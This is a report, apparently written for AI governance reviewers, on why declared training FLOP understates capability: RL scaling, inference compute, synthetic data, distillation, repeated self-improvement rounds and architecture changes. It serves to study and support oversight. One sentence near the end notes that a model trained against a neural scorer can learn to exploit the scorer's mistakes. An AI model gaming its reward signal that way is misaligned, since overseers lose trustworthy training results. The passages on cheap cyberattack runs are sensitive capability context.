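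The cause is also disputed. Sceptics often point to how little a model learns from one right-or-wrong mark after thousands of tokens. Critics reply that a constant disadvantage only shifts the curve to the right on a logarithmic scale. The slope is lower only if learning per FLOP gets worse as training goes on, which longer chains of thought could cause. If the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That would halve the slope, though a developer could avoid some of the loss by limiting length or finding better training problems.

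Another reply is that the charts leave out some of RL's benefits. RL can improve a model's performance when it has plenty of time to reason, so a comparison at a fixed amount of reasoning understates the gain. RL also teaches skills for which there is little text to learn from, and developers may keep paying for those skills even where pre-training would raise an average score more cheaply.

For a decision about one training run, the weakest part of the sceptical argument is its assumption that the method is fixed. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling of an early version of their recipe from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. That would barely change a declared FLOP total.

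## How much capability can inference compute add after a run is approved?

Approval would apply to a model's training. Afterwards, users decide how much inference compute to use on each problem, and they can vary that amount by a factor of thousands. RL for reasoning has made this choice matter more, because a model that has learned to check its work and try again can use the extra compute.

### How users turn computation into better answers

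A user can use more inference compute by letting the model reason for longer, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls sequential scaling. Another way, parallel scaling, is to make many independent attempts and choose among them. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance that at least one is right, and a thousand make it nearly certain. The user still has to recognise the right one. That is easy for a program that comes with tests, or for a cyberattack that either opens the target system or doesn't. For an essay, the user needs a vote among the attempts or another model's judgement, and either may pick a bad one.

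Search combines the two approaches by exploring several partial solutions and spending more computation on the promising ones. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. When the trained network chose moves directly, its Elo rating was 3,055, about the level of a professional player. With search and the same parameters, its rating was 5,185, far above any human.

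Developers also build agents, in which a program called a scaffold gives the model tools, such as a command line, and calls the model repeatedly until the task is finished. Several agents can work on different parts of a task at once, and a single agent may process tens of millions of tokens.

None of this inference compute appears in a training declaration, which counts only the training run. Even if a reviewer added it for a few problems, the declared total would barely change. Using 10,000 times the compute of a 1,000-token Chinchilla answer on a single problem would take less than 1/400,000 of the compute used to train the model.

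### Ord's argument about deployed models

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, first set out the consequences for training thresholds in an earlier paper. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from estimates that ten times the inference compute often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. He turns them into a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude:

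effective orders = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

In his main example, users of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP increase its inference compute 10,000-fold and get the performance of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. His own rule equates that increase with 2.8 orders of magnitude more training compute, which gives about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. The underlying estimates give a range of 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. So a model could pass under a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP and later perform like models well above it.

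Ord knew that many techniques stop helping at some point, and that a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. He expected developers to raise those limits, and pointed to a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark for AI systems. According to Ord, OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau. (The caption in his October version describes the gains as spanning three orders of magnitude, not four.) The chart doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute, because o3 and o1-mini are different models, and OpenAI's large increase in RL compute for o3 may explain part of the difference in scores. Measuring that effect requires testing the same model at several inference budgets.

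A large increase in inference compute also limits how widely a model can be used. If each task takes a hundred times the compute, the same chips can serve a hundredth as many tasks. Ord therefore expects the danger to appear first in a small number of valuable tasks, and gives the example of someone seeking the information needed to obtain a chemical or biological weapon. By October he had softened his conclusion, writing that inference scaling would "potentially undermine" threshold rules, where he had written "derail" in the first paper. He added that the most capable models would probably still be those trained with large amounts of compute.

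### What the 2023 estimates support

Ord's exchange rate comes partly from *Trading off compute in training and inference*, an Epoch AI study by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023). They examined several techniques and concluded that the rate depends on the kind of task. The table compares their estimates with Ord's. The last column, calculated from the others, applies each estimate to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

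| Estimate | Inference compute multiplied by | Training compute it replaces | Comparable training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's example | 10,000 | 1,000-fold | 10^27 |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 10,000 | about 630-fold | 6 × 10^26 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, most language tasks | 10 to 100 | about 10-fold | 10^25 |
| The same, tasks that divide into steps | 100 to 1,000 | about 100-fold | 10^26 |
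| The same, answers that are cheap to check | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold | 10^27 to 10^28 |

Only tasks whose answers are easy to check reach the level in Ord's example, and they need ten to a hundred times more inference than he assumed. Villalobos and Atkinson saw this only in programming and formal mathematics, though they named hacking and chip design as other possible cases. Even in the two fields where they saw it, they extended a fitted curve over twice the range of their data, and on an easier mathematics test the gains from further attempts eventually stopped. They had low confidence in the largest figures. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* also describes a trade-off that works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude.

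These estimates are also old, drawn from a board game and from language models built before RL for reasoning. Villalobos and Atkinson could not quantify the effect of chains of thought. The estimates might be too low for current models, so newer data are needed.

### A test on published scores

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) published *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* in August. He did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose draft treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the size in Ord's example. He collected models' benchmark scores and the number of tokens each model had used, then averaged the scores of the ten best models in each range of token budgets.

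Among models released in each half-year, additional tokens brought diminishing gains. Newer models scored higher at the same token budget, and on most tests their best scores came at larger budgets, but the gain per token followed no consistent trend over time. Models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the best performance still requires both training and inference compute, and that training compute thresholds remain useful.

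The averages cannot prove that training compute was the cause, because the models came from different developers and dates, and a developer that can afford a large run can probably also afford better data and post-training. He also compared two more closely matched models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every budget. It gained 5.15 times as much per extra token as the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Each line is based on only three settings of reasoning effort.

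The larger model tended to gain more on the harder benchmarks. This suggests that a small model with a big inference budget will catch up on easy tasks before hard ones. In his conclusion, Ruiloba Portilla at one point states the opposite, that inference substitutes best for training on harder tasks, but his own comparison doesn't support that.

He estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. His evidence is GPQA Diamond, a science test on which models trained with about 10^25 FLOP scored 70% using 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, whereas 1.4 orders would be a factor of 25. The corrected figure is still within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks, but closer to the bottom, so inference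 looks like a somewhat better substitute for training than he reports.

### Why a ratio of tokens is not a ratio of compute

Both figures are token counts, and each token takes less compute on a smaller model, in proportion to N. How much smaller the model is depends on how its developer divided the training compute.

| How the tenfold difference in training compute arises | Size of the smaller model, relative to the larger | Ratio of tokens | Ratio of inference compute |
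|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | the same | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Split evenly between size and data | 1/3.16 | 14.4 | 4.5 |
| Size only | 1/10 | 14.4 | 1.4 |

With an even split, cutting training compute tenfold would require only 4.5 times as much inference compute, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. The two gpt-oss models are closer to the first row. The smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its parameters per token and the larger uses 5.1 billion, so the larger needs only about 1.4 times as much compute per token, despite the ninefold difference in training compute. A reviewer can't determine which row applies from GPQA token counts alone, but can from the declared N and D.

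Long contexts complicate the count further. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes the cost of a token as proportional to model size at short context lengths. As the text grows, the model also has to compare each new token with everything before it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write the full cost as roughly

2N + 2 × layers × attention width × context length

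At a context of about 107,000 tokens, a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192 uses as much compute attending to earlier tokens as it does multiplying by its weights. Producing a token at that point takes twice as much compute as producing one at the start.

The estimate also depends on which model's inference use is the baseline. In one of Villalobos and Atkinson's examples, a small model generates many programs and submits a few, which lets it match a model with ten times its training compute. It uses 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute than the larger model, but 3 orders more than its own normal use. The second figure is the relevant one because Ord's example multiplies a model's own normal use. If that rate held over four orders, his 10^24 FLOP model would perform like one trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about fifty times less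 than he suggests, but still above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Diminishing returns without a ceiling

Ruiloba Portilla infers from the flattening curves that a given amount of training limits how much inference can add, but diminishing returns alone do not imply a limit. Under a straight-line law like the one that fitted Berkeley's mathematics run, each extra token adds less than the one before, yet the score has no upper limit.

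The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found roughly this pattern in cybersecurity. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the company Irregular, reports that success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a criminal group could afford thousands of them.

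AISI also had seven models attack simulated computer networks, and found that performance did not plateau up to 100 million tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the operator.

Inference compute affects other kinds of task differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. They gave each model a large token budget, had it summarise its earlier work when the context filled up, and let it submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs they told it whether each answer was right.

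| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested up to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

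HealthBench comes closest to a true ceiling, since more than 600 times the usual budget added almost nothing. The small gains in software are weaker evidence of a ceiling, because evaluators already use large budgets there and the test less than doubled them. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so its average gain was between one and two problems.

On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it was not. The headline scores also count a run as successful if any submission was correct, which overstates performance on tasks where a user could not tell which submission was correct. But an attacker who can see whether an exploit works does not have this problem, so the more generous scoring is realistic for some of the most worrying uses.

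Newer models generally gained more from extra inference compute. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while most later ones kept improving up to larger budgets. Two versions of the same model can also differ. When AISI first tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues tested a newer version on one of those networks, its performance levelled off, probably because it was already completing most of the steps.

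AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, expresses the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on short cyber tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. So a reviewer who relied on tests at 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated the same models by about a year of progress.

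### Gains that come from outside the model

Inference is one of several ways to improve a model that has finished training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, call these improvements non-model gains and divide them into three main types:

- Inference gain comes from more computation per task. With a new way of combining its attempts, an open model with about 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
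- Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning. Google's Big Sleep, a language model equipped with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability.
- Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data, undisclosed vulnerabilities or government expertise.

Goemans and colleagues expect robots, models that keep learning during use, and interactions among many deployed systems to add further gains later. They consider inference gain the easiest to forecast because researchers have begun to fit scaling laws to it. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate, and outsiders struggle to determine even the current level of asset gain.

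Critics answer that the underlying model still limits what scaffolds and extra computation can achieve, and that most of the impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept much of this, but they worry that more people will be able to reach a given dangerous level of capability, even if the highest level still depends on the best models. This makes the critics' objection less reassuring to someone reviewing a smaller run, because a model well behind the frontier may be harmless at ordinary inference budgets and still cross a fixed danger level at a large one.

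*The Inference Gap* (2026) describes the regulatory problem in similar terms. Developers can keep a training run below a threshold and then use heavy inference, and safety tests at one fixed inference budget miss abilities that appear with longer reasoning. The paper adds that auditing is difficult because some developers hide the chain of thought, and a visible one may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

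One response is to supervise inference directly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed twenty ways to do so and found that the technology needed for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitoring hardware can currently distinguish training from inference by the pattern of computation, but the two may become more alike. A promise to limit inference would therefore be hard to enforce in the cases that matter most to an international agreement.

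### What a reviewer could still bound before training

The application gives a physical limit on how much inference the applicant can run. Inference takes about a third as much compute per token as training, so a cluster that trained a model on D tokens can process about 3D tokens in the same time at the same efficiency. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or 84,000 agent runs of 50 million tokens each. The real number would be lower, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than in training, and long contexts take extra compute. The limit no longer applies if the applicant publishes the parameters or someone steals them, because others can then run the model on their own chips.

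The training plan also indicates how well the model will use a lot of inference compute. Goemans and colleagues note that extra inference did little for earlier models and that RL changed this. Ord suggests applying a lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, to models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference, and 10^26 to the rest. He admits that this would make the rule more complicated and blur its boundary. A reviewer deciding on a single run could instead treat planned RL on long attempts as a reason to expect larger gains after approval.

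The best available evidence for the size of those gains would be tests of the applicant's previous model, at steadily increasing budgets, on the abilities that worry the reviewer. Goemans and colleagues recommend asking what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, because nobody can establish its absolute limit. An attacker with $10,000 could afford about a thousand runs of up to 50 million tokens each at AISI's average cost. If the previous model's performance is still rising at the largest budget tested, the reviewer has only a lower bound on the gains. Even if performance has levelled off, the tests may underestimate the new model's gains, because newer models tend to keep improving up to larger budgets than older ones.

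Any estimate of how much capability inference compute can add goes out of date as computation gets cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of reaching a given score on a widely used index of AI benchmarks fell by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging his data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Part of that fall comes from newer, more efficient models, so running the approved model would not get cheaper as quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had also grown 2.6-fold in a year, and capacity for running agents 4.6-fold. A reviewer who assumes a budget for attackers should therefore date the assumption and set a time to revise it, because a sum that buys 50 million tokens at approval may buy several times as many before the model is released.

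## How should compute spent on synthetic data and teacher models be judged?

Developers can also use inference compute before a training run by having an existing model produce the training data. In the simplest version, the model rewrites web pages or writes new text for pre-training. In distillation, a student model trains on the output of a teacher model, which is usually stronger. A more ambitious plan is to have a model use a lot of compute on each problem, train a successor on the improved answers, and repeat the process with the successor. The 6ND formula leaves out both the compute used to produce such data and any benefit from its quality.

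### Rewriting the web for pre-training

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study done mostly at Meta, covers more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The researchers started with unfiltered pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, and used a 7-billion-parameter model to make three kinds of synthetic text: pages rewritten in clear, encyclopaedic English, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the pages. They trained models on each kind alone, on web text alone and on mixtures, and compared the models' losses on ordinary English text.

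At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rewritten text alone gave no speed-up, and textbooks alone did notably worse than web text. For a model of fixed size, training on a fifth of the tokens takes a fifth of the compute. If the gain held for a run of 10^24 FLOP, the run's effective compute would be 5 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP relative to training on web text alone.

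An applicant would probably gain less than that. Frontier developers already filter their web text, and Kang and colleagues compare their encyclopaedic rewriting to aggressive filtering, so part of the gain may come from improving poor starting data. They also say their trends need checking above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic text would hardly help a reviewer. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model rewrites a third of the training text for a 70-billion-parameter model. Reading and rewriting text takes about 4N FLOP per token, where N is the rewriting model's parameter count, so this adds roughly 2.5% to the training compute. A larger generator would use more compute but would not necessarily produce better data. In Kang and colleagues' tests, text from an 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter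 model, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion model's, and was worse in the encyclopaedic style.

Scaling laws still worked within each mixture. A curve fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the loss at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%. But each mixture had its own curve, and some crossed. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens, and its lead seemed to shrink as models grew. An applicant who changes the mixture after the pilot runs therefore needs to repeat them with the new mixture.

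Several teams had earlier predicted that models trained on other models' output would get worse, an effect called "model collapse", and one experiment with a very small model found harm when synthetic text made up as little as 1% of the data. Kang and colleagues saw no such decline with rewritten text, though their results with synthetic textbooks partly fit the prediction. A reviewer can therefore no longer assume that a large share of synthetic text will hold a model back. However, Kang and colleagues' study covered only one round of generation and training, while the earlier warnings were mainly about repeated rounds. It also provides little evidence about specialised data. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) studied a way to turn pre-training documents into training data for mathematical reasoning, and the scaling laws it found need not apply to general text.

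### Learning from a stronger model

In one form of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. These contain more information than the text alone because they also show which other tokens were plausible. In the other form, the student trains on text the teacher has written. This doesn't require access to the teacher's parameters, so it works with a model that another company sells as an online service.

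Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied the first form at Apple, with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a law that predicts the student's loss with an error of about 1%. With simplified operation counts, the full compute is

C ≈ 6N_S·D_S + 2N_T·D_S + 6N_T·D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The first term is the student's training, the second is the teacher's work in producing probabilities for the student's tokens, and the third is the teacher's own training.

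If a developer has to spend compute on all three, distillation always produces a worse model than ordinary training with the same total compute. It saves compute only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. Even then, ordinary training catches up once the compute budget is large enough, and larger students need a larger budget to reach that point. But an applicant will usually have a teacher already, either its own last model or one that somebody else has published, and distillation will then save compute.

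Busbridge and colleagues also found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers with equal losses are equally useful, even if one took far more compute to train. A better teacher can produce a worse student if the student is too weak to imitate it, a problem known as the capacity gap.

These results concern loss on ordinary text. Distillation of reasoning has given more striking results, the best-known being DeepSeek's. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company sampled several answers to each problem from an intermediate version of its reasoning model R1 and kept only the correct ones. Together with some general material, these made up 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens. DeepSeek then used the examples to fine-tune six openly available models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters.

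*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, whereas a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with RL solved 47.0%. R1 itself scored 79.8%. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students also beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematics. DeepSeek compared only one directly trained model, so a better RL recipe might have narrowed the gap. Still, a forecast from that model's RL curve would have badly underestimated the student of the same size.

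Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* how few examples a student model may need. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write out its reasoning for each. From these they chose 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At the H100's top speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, that is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/40,000 of a 10^24 FLOP training run.

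| Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None (original Qwen model) | 26.7% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% |
| 1,000 chosen by Muennighoff and colleagues | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% |
| Gemini, the teacher | 60.0% |

Forcing the student to keep reasoning when it tried to stop raised its score from 50.0% to 56.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so the score gap between training on 1,000 chosen examples and training on all 59,000 is one problem. By the team's own grading, only 53.6% of the chosen examples had correct answers. A later version that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's did better.

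Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the original model had already learned to reason from its pre-training data, and that the examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) overstates the evidence by presenting this as a finding. The main experiments used a single original model, so they do not show whether a weaker one would have gained as much, and examples from a strong teacher may also pass on methods the student lacked. A reviewer should have looked for the ability when approving the pre-training run if it was already there, and needed to know about the teacher if it came from Gemini. In both cases, the fine-tuning used far too little compute to alert the reviewer.

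### Three totals for the same student

The compute attributed to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model depends heavily on what a reviewer counts. DeepSeek trained the student two or three times on a dataset of about 4.3 billion tokens. Three passes take about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP (6 × 3.2 × 10^10 parameters × 1.29 × 10^10 tokens).

The teacher uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing the examples took about 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP. DeepSeek does not say how many attempts it discarded. If it kept one in four attempts, generation took 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. That is consistent with the 5,000 GPU-hours it reports for creating the data, during which its chips could have performed at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP.

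Pre-training the teacher took an estimated 2.7 million GPU-hours, which comes to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips averaged a third of their top speed. RL for R1-Zero and R1 took another 142,000 GPU-hours, which would add about 5% to the compute at the same average speed and probably adds less in practice.

| What the reviewer counts | Added compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The student's fine-tuning | 2.5 × 10^21 | 2.5 × 10^21 |
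| Generating the data | 1.3 × 10^21 | 3.8 × 10^21 |
| Training the teacher | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 |

The reviewer can use the smallest total to work out how many chips the applicant needs for the run and whether the cluster could also be doing something else. The total is almost no guide to the model's ability, because fine-tuning on the same number of tokens of bad mathematics would take exactly as much compute.

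Adding data generation, as European Union guidance already calls for in many cases, raises the total by half. The added compute shows how hard the applicant worked to improve the data, and it could be much more informative for other runs. If DeepSeek had kept only one attempt in a thousand, generation would have taken almost 130 times as much compute as the fine-tuning. The count would show this only if it included discarded attempts. In the s1 experiment, Gemini answered 59,029 questions, but the student trained on only 1,000 of the answers.

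Adding the teacher's training compute makes the total about 900 times larger and puts the student in the same class as R1, roughly in line with the student's mathematics score. But the same 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP would also be added to the total for the student with 1.5 billion parameters, which nobody would expect to match R1. The s1 student's total would have to include all of Gemini's training compute for just 1,000 examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues could not have declared that figure because Google has not published it.

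All three totals also omit Alibaba's pre-training of the student's base model. That pre-training took about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, or 77 times the compute of the fine-tuning run, and Muennighoff and colleagues say Qwen was pre-trained on trillions of tokens. An applicant who starts from a published model should always have to name it and include its training compute, because the new run is only the last stage of a much longer training process.

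The teacher's performance may be a better guide to the student's. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's compute affects the student's loss only by changing how well the teacher performs. In both reasoning experiments, the student came close to its teacher's AIME score without passing it. A reviewer could test the teacher before the run starts and assume, as a first estimate, that the student will match it on any skill the data cover. The student could still exceed that estimate, since some of Apple's student models beat their teachers and an applicant can continue with RL after distillation.

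### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

If a student model can at best match its teacher, distillation spreads capability without raising it. Ord describes how AlphaGo Zero got past this limit by using inference compute for search, which turned each version of the model into a better teacher.

The program's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search improves this quick guess by running the network thousands of times to explore moves and replies.

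In each round, the program used search to play 25,000 games against itself. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of each game. The improved network could then choose some moves directly that had previously required a search. It also made the search stronger, so the next round's games provided better training data.

After 36 hours, the program, using search, was stronger than the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. Training continued for 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. It stopped improving the program when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's output.

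Together, the rounds took a lot of compute, though each was a small fraction of the total and DeepMind did not need a bigger network for each one. Nearly all of the compute went to inference, so a reviewer who counted only the training steps would have missed almost all of it. If the search calls the network 1,000 times for each move, generating a position takes over 300 times as much compute as training on it once.

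### Would repeated rounds work for language models?

Ord suggests an equivalent for language models. A developer would let a model reason at length, then train a successor to give the same final answers without the reasoning. The successor would give better quick answers, so it should get further when it does reason at length, and the answers it reaches that way could train the next model. Ord calls this a plausible route to rapid self-improvement but says it is not at all clear that it would work. Progress might stop early, each round might require a larger model, or the engineering might take years.

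DeepSeek has already completed two similar steps. It had R1-Zero attempt thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable answers, revised them with help from people and another model, and used them to start training R1. After a stage of RL, it sampled and filtered again to produce most of the 800,000 examples, then retrained its original base model on them. This shows that a developer can use one model's filtered output to improve the next, but it provides little evidence of what a tenth round would add.

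The models distilled from R1 also don't demonstrate the hardest part of Ord's proposal, which is training a model to reach good answers without the extra inference compute. They learned to write long chains of thought like R1's, so they still need a lot of it. AlphaGo Zero's network did learn to play well without search, though far less well than with it.

Go also has an advantage over most language tasks because its rules determine who won. Mathematics and programming come closest, since a program can check many of the answers. For essays, Ord imagines several rounds of editing followed by an assessment of originality and errors, but repeated rounds could reinforce any blind spot in the assessing model. DeepSeek similarly avoided using a neural network to score reasoning during RL because, in large-scale training, the model being trained can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

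Even with a reliable checker, good examples take more compute to produce as the problems get harder. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, each correct solution takes about a hundred attempts, or over half a million tokens at DeepSeek's average length. At one success in 10,000 attempts, each correct solution takes 54 million tokens. As in RL, problems the model never solves contribute nothing to training. Each round of training has to make the model able to solve the next set of problems often enough to produce new examples, or the process stops.

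### Smaller models and cheaper data

Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs that such rounds are becoming practical. He compared the sizes of published models with the sizes that the Chinchilla rule recommends for their training compute. He found that the ratio of actual to recommended size falls by about 42% a year, halving roughly every 15 months. At a given training compute, a model 0.58 times the size trains on 1.7 times as many tokens. Smaller models suit a developer who wants to generate a lot of data cheaply.

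DeepSeek valued the chip time for creating its dataset at $10,000. By one median estimate, the cost of reaching a given score on an index of AI benchmarks falls 73-fold a year. If the cost of such data fell as fast, a developer could produce a dataset of the same quality a year later for about $140. Alternatively, it could spend the original $10,000 on problems that a model of the same ability solves one seventy-third as often.

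Both trends make repeated rounds cheaper, but neither is evidence that any developer is carrying them out, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Developers who serve millions of users would build small models anyway. The cost figure is also based on prices, which depend on competition and profit margins as well as compute. He calculated it by multiplying each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used in one run of the index, so it does not cover the repeated sampling and filtering that good synthetic data require.

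More importantly, the figure tracks the cheapest model that can reach a fixed score. Matching last year's best performance quickly gets cheaper, but a developer trying to surpass today's best model needs better data than that model normally produces, which means paying for heavy inference on a current model. Cheap data is therefore more certain to help developers catch up than to help the leader move ahead.

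There may also be a limit to how small the models can get. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found a size below which a model cannot learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. A developer repeating the process with a small model might see steady gains on common problems but none on rare ones.

The claim that successive rounds could raise capability without larger runs is therefore proven for Go, possible for mathematics and programming, and speculative for most other tasks. Even where it holds, total compute still grows with each round. If a developer uses 5 × 10^22 FLOP per round, including data generation, twenty rounds take 10^24 FLOP, but a reviewer who judges each application separately will see only runs of 5 × 10^22 FLOP. To catch this, the reviewer would have to keep a running total for each line of models,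 including discarded attempts, and retest the latest model whenever the total has grown by an agreed factor.

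## What happens to a forecast when the architecture changes?

A developer can also change the architecture, which is the set of calculations the network performs on the text and how they are connected. Nearly all current language models, including those used to fit the Chinchilla formula, are transformers, which compare each token with earlier ones in a step called attention. An applicant with a different architecture can declare parameters, tokens and FLOP on the same form, but the reviewer has no reason to assume that the transformer's curve from compute to loss still applies.

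Whether the reviewer can correct the curve depends on how it has moved. Reducible loss, the part of the loss that training can remove, falls roughly as a·C^−b, where C is compute. If a new design lowers a and leaves b alone, it reaches any given loss with a fixed fraction of the compute the old design needed. If that fraction is a third, a run of 10^22 FLOP with the new design matches a run of 3 × 10^22 FLOP with the old one, and a run of 10^26 matches one of 3 × 10^26. The reviewer can therefore get the multiplier for every size from one comparison at pilot size. If b changes, the curve's slope on logarithmic axes changes too, and the multiplier depends on the size of the run.

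### An example with crossing curves

Take two invented methods, with C in units of 10^20 FLOP. The old one has a reducible loss of 2·C^−0.05 and the new one 2.2·C^−0.06, so the new method starts out worse but improves faster. Finding the old-method compute that gives the same loss, and dividing it by C, gives the value of each new-method FLOP:

multiplier = (2/2.2)^20 × C^0.2 ≈ 0.149 × C^0.2

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, old method | Reducible loss, new method | Multiplier |
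|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 0.15 |
| 10^22 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.0 |
| 10^26 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 2.4 |

The new method performs worse than the old one in every pilot run of up to 10^22 FLOP. A reviewer who measured the multiplier at 10^22 FLOP and applied it to a run of 10^26 would estimate the run's effective compute at 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The true figure is 2.4 × 10^26, more than six times as much.

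Pilots at several sizes would reveal the trend, because the multiplier rises by a factor of 1.6 with each tenfold increase in compute, but they would not show precisely where the curves cross. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting points. With an error of that size in two pilots, at 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, the new method's exponent is uncertain by about 0.003. Even if its loss at 10^22 FLOP is exactly right, the curves could then cross anywhere from about 4 × 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP. More pilots would narrow the range, but the applicant has to pay for them.

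### What happened with earlier designs

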